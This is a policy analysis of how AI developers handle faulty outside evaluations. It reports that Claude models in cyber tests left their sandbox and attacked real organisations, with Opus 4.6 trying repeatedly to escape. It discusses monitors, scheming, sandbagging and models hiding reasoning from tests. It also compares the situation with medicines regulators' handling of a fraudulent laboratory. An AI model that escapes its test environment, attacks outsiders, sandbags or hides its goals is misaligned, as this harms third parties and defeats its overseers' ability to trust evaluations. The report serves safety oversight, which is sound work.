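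Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It has since resumed them under a set of practices. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept the practices, and says it follows them too.

Partners should run cyber tests in a hardened environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Before testing starts, the partner should have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision, and confirm that each exercise has a solution. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves that scope, the monitor should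 alert a person and end the run.

The prompt must also state what the model may and may not do, and it should give instructions instead of describing the environment. If someone leaves a connection open, the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and could lead the model to treat whatever it finds as simulated, whereas the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies.

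Checking the connection would probably have prevented all four incidents. The other practices are harder to judge. A written limit on scope may lose its effect during a long run. When Anthropic inserted a reminder just before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Irregular's incidents usually happened after hundreds of turns, so the monitor probably matters more than the prompt.

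Checking in advance that an exercise has a solution would not have helped with Opus 4.6, because the model broke its target during the run. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model tried to exit eight times before it turned to other ways of completing the task. The list doesn't appear to include a working way for a model to stop, which would be easy to add.

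Another reason to repeat the checks, Irregular points out, is that people register new websites all the time, so a fictional company name that was safe last month may belong to someone today. Irregular also says that customers typically want results from thousands of simulations or more within 48 to 72 hours. A partner will find it hard to test an environment thoroughly on that schedule, so developers who want reliable evidence may have to allow more time.

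The practices are mainly about preventing harm. They set no deadline for a partner to tell its other customers about a fault, and they don't cover who decides which past scores remain usable. A developer could settle both in its contracts.

### Criticism and METR's investigation

In his September letter, Casar objected that Anthropic's reply gave no sign that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and whose job it was to read them. He also challenged Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the attacks, because nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. Anthropic has since released the Mythos 5 transcript and reported that its cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. That answers part of the complaint,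 but outsiders still can't check the other transcripts.

Security professionals were divided over how much blame the models deserved. Tim Hudson, president of the software library OpenSSL, told Infosecurity Magazine that people could no longer dismiss such cases as isolated. Javvad Malik of the security firm KnowBe4 warned against assuming that an AI had decided to become a criminal, since people had given it the tools, the access and the objective. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio thought the developers had either staged a stunt or paid too little attention during testing. There is no evidence of a stunt, but inattention fits what Anthropic has admitted about its monitoring.

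METR's investigation should provide a more independent account. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests for similar problems had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and it promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's experience suggests that the update should specify which runs the scan covered.

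The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes a separate METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, about the company's use of AI in its own research. In late November, METR still listed no report on the four incidents among its publications. Until one appears, the only detailed explanation of why Claude attacked real organisations comes from Anthropic, which trained the model.

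## How medicines regulators respond when an outside laboratory fails

None of the four developers that used Irregular's faulty environment has said publicly what happened to the scores. In medicine, a regulator makes companies replace faulty evidence or stop selling the product.

The best-documented recent case concerns generic medicines. To sell a generic, a company shows that it is bioequivalent to the original drug, meaning that both release the same amount of active substance in the body, rather than repeating the original's clinical trials. Typically, volunteers take both products at different times, and a laboratory measures the drug level in their blood over the following hours. If the results are close enough, the regulator accepts the original's trials as evidence about the generic. The regulator's view of the generic's safety therefore depends almost entirely on this study, which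 companies often pay a contract laboratory to run.

### What inspectors found at Synapse Labs

Synapse Labs, in Pune, India, ran such studies for companies selling in the European Union. Spanish inspectors examined it remotely in November 2020 and again in November 2022. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2024), they looked at studies from 2009 to 2019 and made five critical findings and one major one. Four of the critical findings were about computer systems and quality controls too weak to protect the data. The fifth was that in more than 20 studies, pairs of volunteers had overlapping blood curves, as if someone had copied one person's results and given them to another. (A US regulator's letter to Synapse puts the number of studies at 18.)

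Synapse accepted most of the findings and could not rule out that someone had deliberately misrepresented data. It later criticized the inspection, but the Spanish agency replied that nothing in the company's response changed the outcome.

Spain asked for a Europe-wide review in June 2023. The following month, the European Medicines Agency's *CHMP List of questions* (2023) asked the companies concerned to comment on the impact and supply evidence of bioequivalence. The review covered every study since Synapse's site opened, including those without suspicious curves. The agency didn't have to prove fraud in any particular study, because it reasoned that the same quality system and senior managers governed all of Synapse's work and that this system had failed to prevent or detect the problem.

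Several companies replied that they had checked their own data with software that looks for overlapping curves and found almost nothing. That wasn't enough, because the software can miss manipulated studies. Suppose someone manipulated 20 of a laboratory's 100 studies and the software detects half of them. It clears the other 10 along with the 80 genuine studies, so 11 per cent of the 90 cleared studies are manipulated.

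### How the agency sorted the medicines

Synapse had tested over 400 medicines for European companies, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023). In December 2023, the agency's committee for human medicines found adequate other data for around 35 of them. It recommended suspending the rest, or refusing them if they were not yet on the market. Some companies asked for a re-examination, which cleared one more medicine. The European Commission made the recommendation binding on 24 May 2024, according to the agency's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024). The agency gives no exact total for suspensions and refusals, but its figures imply at least about 360.

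The committee decided each case by what evidence remained without Synapse's study.

| Evidence that remained | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new study at another laboratory | Keep | Sitagliptin, 100 mg |
| Proof that the drug dissolves and is absorbed so well that no study in volunteers is needed | Keep | Nortriptyline |
| An older study elsewhere that was enough by itself | Keep | Sunitinib, for which guidelines require only a study of fasting volunteers |
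| Older studies elsewhere that covered only part of what the rules require | Suspend | Prolonged-release nevirapine, which needs three types of study |
| Only arguments that Synapse's data were sound, or no reply | Suspend | Many of the others |

The committee was strict about what each study covered. A sitagliptin and metformin tablet came in two strengths, each of which had originally needed its own study. The makers had repeated the study for only one strength before the committee's first opinion, so the other strength was suspended. Makers of olanzapine had a study from another laboratory, but it tested a different crystal form of the drug from the one now in their tablets. They argued that the change was unlikely to matter, and the committee replied that they hadn't shown this. An AI developer has the same problem if it cites a test of an earlier checkpoint to support a claim about a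 later model.

Suspending a medicine can also harm patients who have no alternative. National authorities could therefore postpone suspension for up to two years for medicines they considered critical, provided the maker supplied a new study within one year. The maker of any suspended medicine has to use other data to demonstrate bioequivalence before the suspension can be lifted.

The European Medicines Agency had no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed anyone or failed to work, and many were probably fine. Some companies argued that their safety monitoring had found no problems. The agency answered that such monitoring might not detect a generic that delivered slightly too much or too little of the drug, and that it can't replace proof of bioequivalence in any case. The agency also wasn't persuaded by Synapse's clean record in earlier inspections, since inspectors can miss serious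 violations. The burden of proof was on the companies, as it is on the developer in a safety case.

The European Medicines Agency had used this approach before. After problems at another contract laboratory, it let around 20 generics with adequate data from elsewhere stay authorised and recommended suspending the others, according to its publication *Synchron Research Service*.

### The American regulator's position

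The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also investigated Synapse and raised concerns about five studies. One compared a generic iron product with the reference product in four groups of volunteers. In the first three groups combined, iron exposure from the generic was about 125.4 per cent of that from the reference, just above the limit of 125 per cent. The study passed only when Synapse added the fourth group, where the figure was 83 per cent. In another study, Synapse replaced valid results with those of a repeat analysis without properly investigating why the two sets differed. The study would have failed on the original results.

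Synapse answered some of these concerns by removing the volunteers with suspicious data and showing that the studies still passed. The FDA did not accept this because it left the overlapping curves unexplained, and whatever caused them might also have affected the remaining data. It rejected all data from every study at the site.

The FDA takes a similar approach to laboratories that test medical devices. In February 2024, the FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* warned device companies that a growing number of outside laboratories were fabricating data or copying it from other companies' submissions. The FDA holds the company that submits the data responsible for its accuracy. The company must vet the laboratory and independently verify all its results, even if the laboratory is accredited.

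Two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link and SDWH, received warning letters later that year. The FDA then began checking whether their work had affected past submissions, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens' *Test Anxiety*. In May 2025, Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* reported that the agency had rejected data from both. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* says that each had in several instances copied results or created false or otherwise invalid data, and that the agency will reject everything from them until they deal with the problem.

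Holding the applicant responsible gives it a reason to check its supplier, but a single customer can't detect some faults. The FDA acknowledges that a company may struggle to tell whether a laboratory copied results from an unrelated submission. Unlike the FDA, a company usually can't compare submissions. Irregular's customers were in a similar position. Each could inspect its own test runs, but only Irregular could see that four developers had the same problem, and no regulator was collecting their results.

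### What the laboratory itself must do

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. *Non-conformance management*, a set of training slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reproduces the 2017 edition's requirements for handling faulty work. The laboratory must assess how serious the fault is, including its impact on previous results, and decide whether the work is still acceptable. Where necessary, it must notify customers and recall the work. It must also look for similar faults elsewhere, record what it did, and say in advance who can authorise work to resume.

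*Section 7.10 Nonconforming Work* (2021), by the accreditation body PJLA, explains that if a laboratory finds during a routine calibration that a scale has been reading too high, it must investigate whether the error affected any statement of compliance it gave to customers, and record the investigation. PJLA calls this "reverse traceability". An AI developer has to do the same tracing after a vendor fails, but in reverse traceability the supplier starts it, and the supplier knows sooner what went wrong.

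Tracing affected results depends on the laboratory's old records. In March 2026, the FDA criticised an Illinois laboratory in *Microbiological Testing & Consulting, LLC* (2026) for routinely failing to record details such as which equipment it had used and who had performed a test. The laboratory promised to review its operations but did not commit to a full review of the results already given to customers. In another case, inspectors found cracked and dried-out culture plates at a laboratory run by Eurofins, a large testing company. Eurofins interviewed analysts, reviewed a limited set of records and concluded that the affected results were valid. BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins’ selective recording that 'compromises' data* reports that the FDA saw no basis for confirming the results, because there were no photographs of the plates and Eurofins had admitted that its records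 were unreliable.

The standard's phrase "where necessary" lets a laboratory decide that customers don't need to know. The clause on faulty work requires laboratories to notify only customers, so Irregular could have met that requirement while declining to tell a journalist whether other clients were affected.

### The procedure in five steps

Together, the regulators' decisions and the laboratory standard suggest a procedure for any organisation that relies on outside tests.

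1. Presume that the failed supplier's data are unreliable, including results that look normal.
2. List every decision that used the data.
3. Look for independent evidence that is enough to support each decision without them.
4. Restrict or suspend whatever lacks that support, with a deadline for any exception.
5. Repeat the tests somewhere else, and lift the restriction only if the new results justify it.

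The presumption doesn't always have to cover all of a supplier's work. Regulators rejected all of Synapse's data because nobody could explain the overlapping curves and the quality system had missed them for years. But if a laboratory finds that a scale reads too high, knows the cause, and has reliable records of when the error began, it can limit the recall to measurements made since then. Lachman Consultants' *Two Chinese Testing Labs Come Under Serious FDA Scrutiny* (2025) notes that the FDA has required companies with questionable clinical and bioequivalence studies either to repeat them at another laboratory or to justify their reliability.

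The open internet connection at Irregular could be more like the scale than like Synapse if network logs show which runs used it. Without such logs, a developer should set aside all results from the affected setup, list the system cards and inability claims that cite them, and look for cyber tests run on other infrastructure. If those tests weren't enough, it would apply the protections required for a more capable model while it repeated the affected tests in a sealed environment.

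### How well the procedure fits AI

Retesting is easier for AI in one respect, because a developer that has kept a checkpoint can retest an exact copy of the model without recruiting volunteers. Irregular's customers expect results within days, whereas European regulators gave makers of critical medicines a year to supply a new study. A developer could therefore set itself a deadline of weeks, though sealing and checking the environment would take some of that time. It would also need to have kept the original harness and settings, or it couldn't tell whether a different score came from fixing the fault or from other changes to the test setup.

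Developers can also restrict an AI model more precisely than a regulator can restrict a medicine. The regulator either suspends the medicine or leaves it on sale, but a developer can switch on a filter, remove a tool or limit the model to vetted users. These restrictions work only while the developer controls access, so nobody can impose them on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

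The comparison works less well for training data. Synapse measured tablets but didn't make them, so its failure left the tablets unchanged. A vendor whose labels or environments go into training is more like the supplier of an ingredient. If the ingredient is bad, a drug company can destroy the batch and make another. An AI developer would have to repeat part of the training or show that the damage is negligible, and the Hacker-Opus experiment suggests that retesting may not be enough to show that. The procedure for training data therefore needs an additional step before retesting, where the developer repairs or replaces the model.

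AI vendors also have no inspectorate with comparable powers over them, although laws on AI audits are beginning to create some outside checks. Spanish inspectors could examine a decade of work at an Indian laboratory, and European authorities could then suspend the products of every company that had relied on it. By contrast, the Irregular fault was discovered because Anthropic searched its own transcripts, and each developer decided for itself what to do about its results.

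A developer can partly replace an inspectorate by securing a contractual right to inspect a vendor's records. It's harder to replace the regulator's decision about whether the evidence is reliable. Many of Synapse's customers argued that their own studies were reliable, and they stood to lose a product if the regulator disagreed. A developer reviewing its own evidence shortly before a release has the same incentive to find it reliable. It could give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the release, or agree in advance to accept an outside assessor's judgement.

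Judging whether other evidence is good enough is probably the hardest step to copy for AI. The European committee could keep sunitinib because a published guideline already specified which study was sufficient, and bioequivalence has a numerical pass mark. Few AI tests have such agreed standards. If a developer can no longer rely on one cyber evaluation, it may have another that uses different tasks, tools and limits on effort, but nobody has settled whether the second can replace the first.

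A developer can decide some of this when it writes the safety case. For each claim that depends on a supplier's evidence, it can state what other evidence would be sufficient if the supplier's could no longer be used, and what restriction would apply if no such evidence existed. It would then make that judgement before it knew which supplier would fail or how much a suspension would cost.

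## How outside reviewers have challenged developers' evidence

Outsiders have published detailed objections to two AI developers' arguments, although no official body inspects developers' evidence. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with access to unpublished material. A team of safety specialists reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case, working from little more than the published paper.

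### Three kinds of challenge

A reviewer of the novice example could offer contrary evidence, such as a trial in which beginners with the model got further than beginners without it. The reviewer could also question the evidence itself, for example by showing that some of the vendor's labellers were guessing. Or the reviewer could accept every label but doubt that the labels support the claim that the model gives beginners no meaningful help.

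Contrary evidence is a reason to think the claim is false. Doubts about the developer's evidence, or about the inference from it to the claim, only remove a reason to think the claim is true, so a reviewer can argue strongly for them and still believe the claim. The developer can answer a doubt about the labels with better labels, but to answer a doubt about the inference, it has to supply the missing argument, find a different kind of evidence or narrow the claim.

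### The pilot sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), published that October, was a practice version of the risk reports the company might later have to produce under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks. It concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, including models planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. For all nine, it relied on three claims about Claude Opus 4: that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

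According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier rating of the model's autonomy. METR also wrote an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for writing misaligned thoughts in its chain of thought, since such penalties can teach a model to hide such thoughts.

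Anthropic first said that training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This finding made the model's innocent-looking reasoning less reassuring as evidence. METR could raise this doubt because it had asked about an assumption directly and someone at Anthropic could look up the answer.

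METR agreed that the risk was very low and found the redactions justified. It still listed three issues as "significant", meaning that they create meaningful uncertainty about a claim but don't affect the report's main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had listed six, and Anthropic addressed many of METR's points before the final version.

Two of the remaining issues were about hidden motives. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would very probably have revealed itself somewhere, because to stay hidden it would have had to plan its deception without writing any reasoning down. METR replied that a model might leave a bad goal unmentioned without planning to, either instinctively or because it had learned to in training. A model might also recognise a test without reasoning about it, so METR thought Anthropic was too confident that its alignment tests hadn't been compromised.

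The other issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of the actions that sabotage would require. If a research team takes few precautions, a simple action might be enough to spoil its work, so the model's weakness at complex actions would be little reassurance. All three issues concern whether the evidence supports the claim.

METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account was consistent with the answers, but if one in five of the relevant employees knew of a discrepancy, a single interview would have an 80 per cent chance of missing it.

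### Anthropic's argument about automated research

METR's next reviews were more critical of the evidence. One covered the chapter on automated research and development in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic later had to correct the report because its biological filters had not run on vendors' platforms, but METR did not review the chapters on chemical and biological weapons. The chapter it reviewed was about the danger that a model able to do the work of whole research teams could speed up dangerous technologies, including AI itself. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models as very low.

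According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument depended on these premises:

1. Opus 4.6 is not close to being able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, because the model now scored near the top of most of its autonomy tests.
2. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so a model that can't automate AI research can't automate weapons research either.
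3. If a model can't fully automate research, the risk from automated research is low for the time being.

METR agreed with the premise about Opus 4.6 but thought the survey was weak support for it. It thought the premise about other fields was probably right but criticized Anthropic for offering no argument for it. Anthropic could, for example, have compared models with human experts in several fields or asked specialists who had tried to automate their own work. METR said it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate the question itself.

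The one premise METR wouldn't endorse was that only full automation matters. If a model did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of the research, progress could speed up enormously even though the research wasn't fully automated. Improving the survey would not address this objection, because the survey was about whether the model could replace a researcher.

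METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this" and said it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone. It was persuaded largely by its own tests of the model, and by the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field.

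This verdict is harsher than it sounds, because the months of public use that can reassure a reviewer in May had not yet happened when Anthropic released the model in February. Each new model also starts without such a record. METR pointed out that neither Anthropic's claims nor METR's review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic answered some of the criticism by sending METR unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR found this material meaningful but insufficient without outside evidence. In May, METR (2026) published its original review, which it recommended to readers, and an updated version that anticipated two corrections to Anthropic's account of the survey. Both versions include the objections to the survey's design and to the premises about other fields and full automation.

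Anthropic's policy now addresses acceleration. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. According to Webull, Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident about this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. It rated the risk as low, up from very low in the February report. It is unclear whether METR's objection influenced any of this.

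The new definition doesn't fully answer the objection. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI made research dramatically faster while something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed it by as much. It reasons that overall progress would then be steady and the trend might well continue. But if the shortage ended, progress could accelerate quickly.

### The survey of 16 employees

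Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent and one who put it at 45 per cent would have chosen the same answer. All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 per cent, which is not very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 per cent or letting people enter any percentage.

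Finer-grained answers would help only if the employees were well calibrated, meaning that things they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity left it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might do with better tools.

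Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to restore the word "modest", which it had left out when describing the software improvements.

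METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can distort a survey even when nobody feels pressured. Suppose 4 of 20 employees answer "likely" and the other 16 answer "unlikely", and two people in each group have misread the question. If the company contacts only the 4, it corrects two mistakes and reports 2 "likely" answers. If it contacts all 20, it corrects all four mistakes and the count stays at 4.

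The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of protection than Anthropic then used, and its opening lines described the survey as a main input to deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might anchor employees towards understating the model's capabilities.

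METR also wanted more respondents. A small sample can rule out little. Suppose a developer asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model has doubled their output, and none says yes. If the true share were 14 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.86 to the power of 20, or about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore say, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the share is below about 14 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, it would need about 300 people, all answering no.

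However, METR classed the sample size as a minor issue and the coarse answers and poor calibration as significant ones. That ranking seems right, because a bigger sample gives a better estimate of what employees believe, but Anthropic needed to know what the model could do. Employees who use the same tools and follow the same internal discussions may all make the same mistake, and asking 300 of them would not reveal it.

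### Assurance 2.0 and Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for faults in it, as described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise they worked from public documents.

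The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method devised by the safety researchers John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, the latter of whom was one of the reviewers. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the case's conclusion. The author must explain why the lower claims in each step are enough to establish the higher one, and must argue what each test result establishes. Reviewers then search every step for doubts, called defeaters. The author must answer each defeater, or assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the case does not justify its conclusion.

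To weigh a piece of evidence $E$ for a claim $C$, the reviewers asked how much more they would expect to see it if the claim were true than if it were false:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

Suppose a model that is bad at acting stealthily would fail a set of stealth tests 95 per cent of the time, and a model that is good at it would fail them 40 per cent of the time, because it held back or because the testers gave it poor tools. A failure is then only about 2.4 times as likely from a model that lacks the ability as from one that has it. A reader who initially thought both equally likely should end up about 70 per cent sure that the model lacks the ability.

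These numbers are invented, and the reviewers gave none of their own because they considered such estimates too subjective. They used words instead, rating support as "moderate" for the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only "weak" for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The two members who did this work said that it made them examine the evidence closely but that the results weren't directly useful.

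### What the DeepMind reviewers found

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances. If that is right, showing that the model lacks either ability is enough to rule out such harm. The reviewers argued that a model with only one of them could still do serious damage.

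The disagreement over whether severe harm requires both abilities or only one matters a lot to the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has each ability despite its test results, and that the two chances are independent. If severe harm requires both, the chance that the model is dangerous is 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). If either is enough, it is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). The test results are the same in both calculations, so the nineteenfold difference comes entirely from the inference from those results to the safety claim.

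One of the reviewers' defeaters is that a model might not need situational awareness, because the people who deploy it may give it what it would otherwise have to discover, such as internal documents in its prompt or an account with broad permissions. DeepMind could answer this by restricting what the model receives and including those limits in the scope of the case.

The reviewers also gave counterexamples to DeepMind's argument that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because people under ordinary oversight can't cause it. They pointed to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. They also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying bad code. Knight's loss is below the reviewers'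 own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example. The CrowdStrike crash was an accident, and DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage, but if a careless change can get through ordinary checks, a deliberate change that looks careless might too.

The reviewers also doubted the test results themselves. DeepMind had compared the model with very few people, whose scores varied a lot, and had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

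DeepMind had acknowledged both of those weaknesses and had already identified 10 of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. The reviewers objected that it had still said its case would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. They praised DeepMind for being unusually open about its argument and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

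The reviewers couldn't find public answers to many of their questions. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it only as research. This affects how strictly the case should be judged, and they applied the standard for a release. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees, or whether the claim covered the model by itself or the model with tools and memory. DeepMind had cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence about human oversight, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling in the paper and had no records of how staff supervise the model. Some of their defeaters might disappear if DeepMind released such documents.

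The two sets of reviews suggest that inside access helps reviewers find facts that aren't public. Barrett and colleagues could criticize DeepMind's reasoning in detail because it was public. METR needed inside information to discover that a survey response was missing and that training had put pressure on a model's chain of thought.

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is "significantly redacted" if the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully judging whether they agree with its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can also request a review of any Risk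 Report, and the results may be public or private.

The capability condition is circular because Anthropic has to submit to review only after it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. METR's main complaint in May was that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that a model was far below that threshold. If Anthropic makes the same mistake with a later model, the rule won't trigger an outside review to catch it, although the trust could.

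Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board and with the trust's approval. The reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous capabilities and have no financial interest in Anthropic. Their revenue, reputation and success should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so an assessor that earns most of its income from AI developers could still qualify.

Anthropic must show each section of the report to at least one reviewer, with redactions only where the law or its own legal rights require them. It can divide the sections among reviewers, which would help with topics like weapons research that METR didn't feel qualified to judge. But if no single reviewer reads the whole report, a fault that affects several sections is easier to miss.

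Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. These terms are better than METR's terms for its February review, when Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR said it wanted future arrangements to let Anthropic make redactions but not veto publication. METR staff embedded at Anthropic now have terms close to that.

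Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, but METR took 52 days to review one chapter of the February report and 69 days to review the pilot. Anthropic also allows the review to finish after its board and the trust have considered the report, so objections may arrive too late to affect the decisions they concern. Anthropic hopes to change this.

There is no public sign that the policy has required a review since August 2026. In the August report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold, so the compulsory rule did not apply. thezvi noted at the time that the trust had not requested a review either, and thought it should request one for the next report at least. SecureBio's current review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons therefore appears to be voluntary. It also wouldn't satisfy the compulsory rule, because SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission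 to publish.

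## What must be recorded, and what the law requires

Anthropic's rule on outside review depends on the company's own judgement of its models. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models also have to satisfy a regulator, and from 2028 Illinois will require them to hire an auditor every year.

### When the European Code requires outside testing

The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. Their developers must assess and reduce severe risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole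 Code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) cautions that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, even for signatories.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the testing rules, which require signatories to assess at least four risks before putting a model on the market: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent outsiders test it, with two exceptions.

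One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference must have been through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code came out. This stops a developer from comparing each model with the last exempt one, which would let risk increase in small steps.

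The exception still relies heavily on benchmarks, whose errors can hide a real difference between models. On the invented benchmark, where 30 of the 100 tasks are impossible, a reference model that solves every working task scores 70. A much stronger model also scores 70, so it could appear similarly safe. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

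The other exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. When it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must also allow for the uncertainty left by the missing test. It doesn't need the regulator's permission to use the exception, but it must justify the exception in its report.

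### What evaluators get and what the regulator sees

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. A single fee does not obviously make an evaluator dependent, so the definition probably allows paid evaluators. It is harder to apply to a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

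Developers must give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's chain of thought, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also provide relevant training data, past test results, computing power and engineering help. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most tests. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train a model on their questions.

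The developer then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would fail, which is close to a safety case with its defeaters listed. It must include all relevant test results and describe how the testers drew out the model's abilities, what access external evaluators had, and why the developer chose those evaluators. It should also attach the evaluators' own reports as far as confidentiality allows. The duty appears to cover unfavourable results too, so a developer that commissioned three assessments and published one favourable report would still have to tell the AI Office about the other two.

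For each test, the developer must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. That is enough to understand the test's format, but too few to find rare faults reliably. If a model cheated in 2 per cent of runs, five samples would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must disclose any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if the Office hasn't asked for it.

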